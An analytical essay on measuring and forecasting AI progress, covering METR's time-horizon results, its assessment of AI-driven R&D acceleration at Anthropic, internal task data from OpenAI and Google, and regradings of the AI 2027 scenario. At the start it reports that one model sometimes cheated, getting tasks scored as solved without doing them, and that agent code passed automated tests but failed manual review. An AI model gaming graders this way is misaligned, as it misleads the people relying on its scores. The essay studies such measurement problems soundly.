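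METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. The model sometimes cheated, meaning it got a task marked as solved without doing it properly. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The two higher figures are also well beyond the longest task in METR's set, which Todd gives as 30 hours, so the estimate was affected by a lack of long enough tasks as well as by the scoring choice.

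No way of scoring cheating suits every purpose. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with research skill when the model has only shown skill at fooling the scorer. Someone forecasting when AI can do research unaided should care mainly about honest successes, but should also remember that another reasonable rule would have changed the 11.3-hour figure severalfold.

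### When the test differs from the work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, but a high score may not mean the work is useful. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AI agents whose code often passed all the automated test cases but very rarely passed a manual review. Code that passes its tests may still need a lot of work before anyone would add it to a real project.

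Measuring the work directly is difficult too. METR ran a trial of how much AI speeds up experienced developers, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the results became unreliable because the developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up. AI was least likely to help with the remaining tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the speedup.

AI companies have more data, but much of it measures something other than research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true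 effect is smaller.

Staff surveys give higher numbers still. Anthropic reported that its employees had become four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI help would then have to be worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

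### METR's study of Anthropic

All these problems affected the most important measurement of 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it was able to see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute (the computing power that goes into training), records of how efficient the training methods were, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, surveys and about fifteen interviews. In a few cases Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to share even with METR.

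The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the pattern of scores, so not every model has to be run on every benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

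METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the scatter of the scores and not doubts about the index itself.

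Including unreleased models changed the measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues quote its guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the overall rate of progress is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues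 give the same estimate for what they call the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up in overall progress that comes from AI doing research rather than from more money, staff or computing power.

Their estimate depends heavily on the 80%, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were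 very unsure how to fit it together.

The other public evidence is weaker. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

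METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This was just after the start of METR's comparison period, so that period was already fast for the industry as a whole. Anthropic may have been slower than the industry then, in which case some of its later speed came from catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Progress can therefore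 speed up because people have found a better method, even when AI has done little of the research.

Small differences in the estimate have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the company has crossed it, and a different choice of baseline could move the estimate above or below two.

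### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam looked instead at how well AI does the everyday work of AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its AI systems completed internal tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for its Gemini Argon model, covering a single period. In November, OpenAI updated its figures with a revised method and a longer series.

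In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's own number to get the first figure, because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and its tools sometimes fail.

These horizons are far shorter than the ones forecasters derive from benchmarks. A common rule of thumb is that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the Epoch index. According to Naam, estimates of this kind are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates work out at almost nine hours for OpenAI and just over six for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

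Some of the gap may come from the conversion. Todd used a similar link to Anthropic's index and expected Mythos to reach an 80% horizon of about six hours. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows four hours, so Todd's estimate was about 50% too high even on METR's own tasks.

More of the gap may come from whose speed is measured. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths reflect the speed of their own experts, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam acknowledges this difference but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. He is right that it doesn't explain the whole gap, but a threefold or fourfold gap is a much weaker case against the benchmarks than a 33-fold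 or 41-fold one.

Steady exponential growth would soon close any constant gap, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Naam therefore puts more weight on the trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted. If performance on real work keeps falling further behind performance on benchmarks, moving the scenario's dates back by a fixed amount will not be enough.

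Four months is a short period for such a claim, because METR's recent trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who get a better model will probably give it harder work, so the success rate on one-hour tasks can stay flat even though the model has improved. Similar choices of task spoiled METR's trial with developers. These problems don't prove Naam wrong, but they make the slow growth in OpenAI's figures hard to interpret.

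### More inputs or better researchers

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who looked for another cause of Anthropic's acceleration. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but they leave open how much came from AI.

Their explanation requires inputs to have grown faster than before. If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points to an index, the index rises in a straight line when spending grows by a steady percentage each year. The line bends upwards only if that percentage rises or each dollar starts to produce more.

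METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments or buy more data. METR saw staff numbers and some data on these other inputs, but its full analysis is not public. It also names causes other than AI as one reason its estimate might be too high. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the AI-attributable figure would fall from about 1.7 to 1.45.

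Part of the disagreement may come from classifying the same event in different ways. When Anthropic spends more on running its own models as research assistants, an economist can count the money as an input, while METR can count the resulting progress as due to AI. Anthropic would have to publish how much it spends on AI agents for research and how much on everything else, for the years before October 2025 and the period since, to let readers tell the two explanations apart.

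### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements behind METR's and Naam's figures have little in common. The figures look incompatible mainly because people use both to estimate how soon AI will be able to do research by itself.

| | METR | Naam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
| Tasks | Well-specified, easy to check | Everyday internal work |
| Quantity | Speed of progress compared with the past | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time |
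| Result | About twice as fast | 16 and 9 minutes |

AI can speed up research without handling long tasks alone. If a researcher's eight-hour day consists of thirty 16-minute tasks and AI does fifteen of them almost instantly, she works twice as fast and finishes in about four hours, even though AI did no task that would have taken her longer than 16 minutes. Anthropic's staff told METR that their speed-up came mainly from this kind of assistance rather than from AI working on its own.

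This removes only part of the tension. A company whose researchers work twice as fast does not make progress twice as fast, because its experiments still need time on expensive chips. Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. So if METR is right about AI's share, AI must be doing much more than in this example, where it does half the work. Naam's figures make that harder to believe. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard, because an assistant that fails half the time may still save a researcher hours if she can spot a bad result in a minute.

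The findings do conflict over which trend to extrapolate. Projecting METR's speed-up forward leads one to expect automated research soon, as the AI Futures forecasters did after reading the report, while projecting OpenAI's task data forward leads one to expect that AI will need human direction for much longer. METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon, but Naam sees real work falling further and further behind the benchmarks.

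Better data could settle much of this. If Anthropic published success rates on its internal tasks, as Naam urges, people could compare a speed-up and a task length measured at the same company. OpenAI could keep a fixed set of clearly described real tasks, run every new model on it and have experts judge the results. That would show whether its 80% horizon is growing slowly or its staff are giving the models harder work.

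### What a series needs before it can date a milestone

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of the public data available for the job. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and concluded that a trend line should not yield a date until its author has answered five questions:

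- Is it explicit what the series measures, and for which population of tasks?
- Have people observed both the outcome and the thing that is supposed to predict it on enough of the same systems?
- When a benchmark changed, did anyone work out how the old scores correspond to the new ones?
- Does the record include the test conditions and the computing power each model could use?
- Does the stated uncertainty allow for measurements that come from the same source?

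Many forecasts have too little data behind them. Predicting time horizons from training compute requires systems for which both are known, and Costa found only seven. Companies had disclosed too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but METR had not measured a horizon for any of them. Even if seven points fit a line neatly, they cannot show whether compute, better methods or different test conditions produced the trend.

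METR's own measure illustrates the third question, because METR has replaced its original task set, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. On the seven systems measured with both, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Anyone who joined the new scores to the old ones without adjusting them would see growth speed up by about a fifth at the switch, even if the models were still improving at the same rate. Detecting a mismatch half that size would take about 31 systems measured with both versions.

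The public record also depends heavily on METR. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 came from Time Horizon 1.1. These 52 share tasks and scoring methods, so an error in either could affect them all. Costa argues that other groups need to run long series of their own, but does not blame METR, whose documentation made the audit possible. The audit is a preprint by a single author who selected the systems, so its percentages describe that sample and not all AI evaluation.

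The November findings are only moderately strong on these questions. METR states that its estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and it saw measures of both AI use and progress at the same company. But the redactions hide many of the test conditions, and the index scores, surveys and interviews all come from Anthropic. Naam has data on real work from two companies, but the tasks change from month to month, and OpenAI revised its method between September and November.

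A forecaster can still use such evidence if her forecast date reflects its uncertainty. Suppose a milestone was three years away at Anthropic's old pace, and the new pace stays constant. METR would not be surprised if the new pace were 1.3 times the old one, or three times. The milestone would take about 28 months at the slower of these speeds and 12 months at the faster.

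## Treating a deviation as a slower pace: the grading of AI 2027

A forecaster who trusts her measurements can use them to work out how fast AI is moving compared with her forecast. The group behind *AI 2027* has done this twice for its own scenario. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the speed of AI progress at roughly 65% of what the scenario had predicted. The method has four steps:

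1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or are going in a different direction entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the rest of the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

Rescaling a forecast's speed treats a deviation purely as a delay. A forecaster is justified in doing this only if she has first ruled out that events are moving in a different direction.

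*AI 2027* suits this method well because it was written to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means about an 80% chance that AI would move more slowly. There was therefore reason to expect a score below 1, and a score of 0.65 does not by itself discredit the scenario.

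### How to score a prediction

The group expresses speed as a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that AI is keeping up with the scenario, 2 that it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 that it is moving half as fast. When a benchmark score should reach some level by some date, the simplest way to calculate the multiplier is:

pace = (actual score − starting score) / (predicted score − starting score)

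*AI 2027* started from a score of 72% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace. Flawed problems in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 were also too optimistic. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%.

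The same formula misleads when a quantity grows by doubling. Suppose a forecaster expects a company's revenue to double every six months, from $1 billion to $4 billion in a year, but it doubles only once, to $2 billion. The company has made a third of the predicted gain. Yet it is where she expected it to be after six months, so it has moved at half the predicted speed. For such quantities it is better to compare times:

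pace = time the forecast allowed to reach the actual level / time it really took

OpenAI's valuation is one example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two or three. Lifland later gave the group's valuation score as 0.44 in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog by the technology writer Steve Newman. He also gave the average of the valuation and revenue scores as 0.80, so the revenue score must have been about 1.16. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

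The scores for 2025 varied enormously:

| Indicator | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI software R&D uplift | Rising from the level assumed in April 2025 | By the end of 2025, about at that assumed level | 0.17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Depends on the curve | | 0.66 or 1.04 |
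| Leading company's revenue | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |

The time horizon has two scores because the group compared real progress with two curves. The first came from a graph released with *AI 2027* that showed how time horizons would grow in the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the speed predicted by that curve. The second curve was a central example from the runs of the group's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. Progress ran at 1.04 times the speed predicted by that one. If the group's newer model had existed in April 2025, its prediction would have given a score between the two.

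The corrected curve better represents what the model implied, but readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty one. If time horizons were the only indicator, a pace of 1.04 would put full coding automation in December 2026, and a pace of 0.66 would put it almost a year later. That entire difference comes from choosing, after the event, which curve to count as the forecast.

### Why the average was 65% and not 84%

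AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions in February. The mean score was 75% and the median was 84%. The group preferred to average the predictions within each category first and then combine the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so a plain average would have given almost half the weight to one subject. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53, since the overall mean was 0.75. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the size of training runs. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was extremely unsure because companies disclose so little about their training.

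The group gave compute less weight because it knows roughly how much compute companies will have but is much less sure how capable the resulting AI will be, and because it can track capabilities directly. These are good reasons, since a company can buy every chip the scenario predicted and still fail to build an AI that does research. The choice also lowered the group's own grade, so vanity is an unlikely explanation. But nobody had set the weights in April 2025, and another reasonable grader could have reported 75% or 84%.

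### From a speed to a date

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Other averages give noticeably different dates:

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
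| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The group went beyond this calculation because it expects growth in training compute and the human research workforce to slow. A later takeoff would happen in years when companies are adding chips and researchers at a lower rate, so each step would take even longer than simple rescaling suggests.

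To allow for this, the group used its AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how compute, researchers and automation drive AI progress. It first adjusted the model to produce a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, assuming that compute and labour kept growing at their current rates. It then added back the expected slowdown in that growth, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year later at the start and a year later at the end. The model leaves out AI's ability to speed up hardware research, and including it would make the dates earlier.

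This adjustment is sensible, but it is no longer pure rescaling. The gap between full coding automation and superintelligence has grown from one year in the scenario to two, partly because of a claim about what drives progress. Neither of the two main forecasters simply adopted the resulting date of mid-2028 for full coding automation. In February, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

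### Events that have no speed

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up. It described companies advertising AI agents as personal assistants that few people used. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. Specialised coding agents did much better, as in the scenario, although programmers gave them few instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack.

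AI Futures Project concedes that some of these predictions were easy. For example, *AI 2027* describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification, which they were already doing when it came out. Correct predictions like this are weak evidence that AI is on the scenario's path rather than another. A sceptic who expected agents to stay unreliable for a decade would also have predicted unreliable agents in 2025.

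Some of the mismatches are not about speed, so slowing the scenario down would not remove them. The fictional OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while AI Futures Project put the real lead among top American companies at zero to two months. A reader added that companies now release their best coding models soon after they have them, whereas the scenario had led him to expect months of secret progress. The group agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this. The size of the lead matters to the story because a company with rivals a few weeks behind has less room to pause if its model looks dangerous.

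Another reader asked how the group could mark its predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, as mostly correct. He read a graph from April 2025 as requiring Agent-1 to have an 80% time horizon of between one working week and one month. Claude Opus 4.5, released near the end of 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. The group could reply that it was grading the story's description of Agent-1 rather than a point on a graph, but that description leaves a grader a lot of freedom.

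The published steps give no number or rule for deciding that events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", and the group repeated the steps in August without adding one. As a rough check, if AI were following the scenario's path at 65% speed, most indicators should score near 0.65. In February they ranged from 0.17 to about 1.16. Some of that spread comes from noise and faulty measures, but an average of such different numbers is weak evidence of a common speed.

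### The August regrading

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. AI Futures Project gives the formula for turning this into a date, with 2025.25 standing for early April 2025:

arrival = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75

The formula gives 2027.58, or about the start of August 2027, for the arrival of an Automated Coder. At 60% speed, the date would be early 2028. This calculation assumes that the scenario reaches the milestone at the very start of 2027. The scenario's superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, arrives in March, and using that date instead would give late October 2027. The formula also omits the February adjustment for slower growth in compute and labour, though this matters less for a date only a year away.

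Taken at face value, the two gradings suggest that AI progress sped up in 2026. A pace of 0.65 over the nine months to the end of 2025 would have moved AI about 5.9 months through the scenario, and a pace of 0.75 over the sixteen months to August 2026 would have moved it 12 months. AI would then have covered the 6.1 months in between in seven months, a pace of almost 0.9. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive about two months earlier than the formula implies.

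But the gradings did not use the same predictions. In August the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about compute. It also began to score uplift separately for public models and for models companies use internally, and it left out the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. Removing low scores raises an average even if nothing else has changed. If the SWE-bench prediction counted as one of February's 15 at 0.19, dropping it alone would have raised the plain mean from 0.75 to 0.79. Dropping any compute predictions that were on pace would have lowered the mean.

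Retiring old predictions may be reasonable, since a benchmark score from mid-2025 does not show how far AI has advanced by August 2026. But to allow a comparison over time, the group would need to score the same predictions at both dates and publish the result next to its preferred figure.

The group thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but not its section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up". In that section, the Chinese Communist Party brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring compute. The group thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. The section's technical claims seemed more accurate. It puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about seven months. Its estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI compute also still seemed reasonable,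 though the group was unsure of the real figure.

So the scenario was roughly right about how far behind China would be but wrong, at least so far, about how its government would respond. A forecaster who calls this a delay should say when they expect the response. At 75% speed, an event due in mid-2026 should happen around December 2026. If the Chinese government still hasn't responded as predicted well into 2027, delay will look like a poor explanation for this part of the scenario, whatever happens to time horizons.

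AI 2027 also missed on security. In the scenario, OpenBrain is protected against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, but the group doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

The largest error concerned public salience, or how much attention the public pays to AI. The scenario predicted a rise in a survey result, but the survey showed no progress. The group wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year earlier. They may well be right, but they did not have the same doubts about the indicators on which AI was ahead, and forecasters who look for faults only in the measures they fail will grade themselves too highly.

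The regrading had a small effect on Kokotajlo's own forecast, moving his date for an Automated Coder one month earlier than his model's. He was also struck that the 75% calculation agreed with the group's three other estimates of that date, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. But the four methods are not independent, because the February grading also included time horizons, uplift and revenue among its indicators. A mistake about any of them could push several estimates in the same direction.

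### Newman's objection

Newman thought the most important number was lost in the group's average. He saw AI software R&D uplift, or how much AI speeds up its own development, as the central part of *AI 2027*. The group itself estimated uplift at 17% of the prediction, he wrote, while the 65% came mostly from things with no direct link to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

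Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments on Second Thoughts. Lifland pointed out that the 17% was a pace, not a level of uplift. After the group wrote *AI 2027*, METR published a trial in which experienced software developers took longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The group then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. According to Kokotajlo, uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower level.

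An example with invented figures shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.30 in April 2025 to 1.60 at the end of the year, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift has gained 0.30, as predicted. But if the grader measures from the scenario's starting point of 1.30, uplift has gained only 0.05, and the pace is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17.

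Newman accepted the clarification and corrected his article. His point about weights applies less to the 65% than to the averages the group rejected, because grouping the predictions by category had already reduced the influence of data centres. But he was right that uplift deserves special attention, because it is the only indicator that bears directly on the scenario's feedback loop. The others show that AI is improving and that people are paying for it. Uplift is also the indicator the group can measure least well, and Lifland called the figure for it an educated guess.

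They also disagreed about revenue. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is closely tied to what AI can really do, and that since February it had overtaken the scenario's prediction. Newman agreed that the roughly $60 billion a year OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in was astonishing for such a young technology. But he thought it was low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest, and took this as a sign that businesses find AI hard to integrate and that its abilities are uneven. The two views are compatible. The scenario predicted revenue well, but it did not predict how much an AI with a given benchmark score should earn, so grading it can't show whether Newman is right.

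Their deeper disagreement was about what people can learn from the early years. Newman had written that the predictions of two scenarios, one in which AI improves itself explosively and one in which progress stays complicated and gradual, do not diverge until "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish the scenarios before then. Newman softened the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge much. Lifland expected some evidence earlier, but worried that people would not revise their views because none of it would be obviously decisive.

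### Late by a fixed time, or slower throughout

The argument over uplift shows that the four steps leave out a choice. A forecaster who finds that AI is behind schedule can conclude either that it is moving more slowly and will fall further behind, or that it started late and will stay behind by the same amount.

Even a small early gap can shift the forecast by different amounts, depending on whether it is treated as a fixed delay or a slower pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as roughly one month behind. A fixed delay of one month would move the start of the scenario's takeoff from January to February 2027. If AI instead keeps taking six months to make five months of predicted progress, the takeoff moves to May.

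For uplift, the same evidence gives very different dates depending on whether it is read as a slower pace or a fixed delay. At a pace of 0.17, the 21 months to full coding automation become more than ten years, ending in the middle of 2035. If uplift is instead rising as predicted from a lower start, it was about nine months behind at the end of 2025, and a fixed delay of nine months gives October 2027. Kokotajlo's account of the evidence fits a fixed delay better, so the 0.17 multiplier shouldn't go into an average used to rescale the remaining years. AI Futures Project came close to granting this in August, when it wrote that the revision made it less natural to talk about pace for uplift than for the other indicators.

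By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the same part of the forecast, the speed-up in AI progress due to AI, was five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after publication, they put it at a level that *AI 2027* does not reach until month 24, which is a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's. This estimate depends on METR's partly redacted evidence and measures a slightly different quantity from the one the group had graded before. Even so, uplift had been well behind the other indicators in August. AI can hardly have changed that much in three months, so most of the reversal must come from a change in what the forecasters believed about it. Multiplying the old dates by a new speed could not account for that change, because the group's own model had given such an acceleration a chance of less than 4%.

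## Revising the model after a surprise

When rescaling cannot account for a surprise, a forecaster has to go back to the model that produced her dates. If she entered a wrong number, she changes that parameter and reruns the same equations. If she left out a cause or connected the causes wrongly, she has to change the model's structure. If she suspects an error but can't locate it, she can change the model's output by hand, which is called a judgemental adjustment. Readers see only a new date in each case, but a new parameter usually leaves her account of AI development as it was, while a new structure may amount to a different trajectory.

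### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a model that put AGI in the 2050s and was probably the most influential AI forecast of its time. Scott Alexander reviewed it in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, to find out why its forecast now looked about twenty years too late even though its assumptions had mostly held up.

Cotra counted the arithmetic operations that go into training an AI. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³. To guess how many operations AGI would take, she took a weighted average of comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then estimated the growth of effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. In the model, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

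This model and a later version by Davidson both assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 each year. In 2025 John Crox compared their inputs with Epoch AI's figures for the years since 2020 and found that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 each year. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the earlier model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Steady growth would cover that distance in almost 22 years at the assumed rate and in less than 12 at the actual rate.

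Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the measured gain was about 200%. Dividing her assumed combined growth factor of 3.6 a year by 1.3 gives about 2.8 for physical computation, compared with a measured factor of 3.6. Her assumptions were therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 a year for physical computation and 2.3 a year for algorithms.

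Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate because researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow task but not for AGI. Lowering it made her forecast less accurate, though even 68% would have been far too low. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

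Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on the other three main ones. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted her remark at the time and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. The biological comparisons drew far more criticism but turned out to matter little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Alexander reports that using only the comparison to a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the result.

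Later revisions to the model allow a comparison between changing its structure and changing its parameters. In 2023 Davidson added a mechanism by which AI speeds up its own development, and the median moved ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. When Crox entered Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, the date moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2030.

Nobody has built AGI, so 2030 is also unconfirmed. It only agrees better with what other forecasters now expect. But researchers have measured the growth of effective compute, and the assumed rate was clearly too low. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have shown readers how much the forecast depended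 on the input Cotra had studied least.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The first *AI 2027* model had a structural problem. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. They gave probabilities of about 40% each to a constant doubling time and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

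On the accelerating curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even an infinite number of them takes only a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon after t months is therefore:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months, around the end of 2028, this formula gives an infinite time horizon. The forecasters didn't use it that far, because they switched to another method once AI reached the horizon they required for a superhuman coder. But the shape of the curve matters long before that. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, while another forecaster on the project required only a month and a half. With 2,000 working hours to the year, the two curves give these waiting times:

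| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

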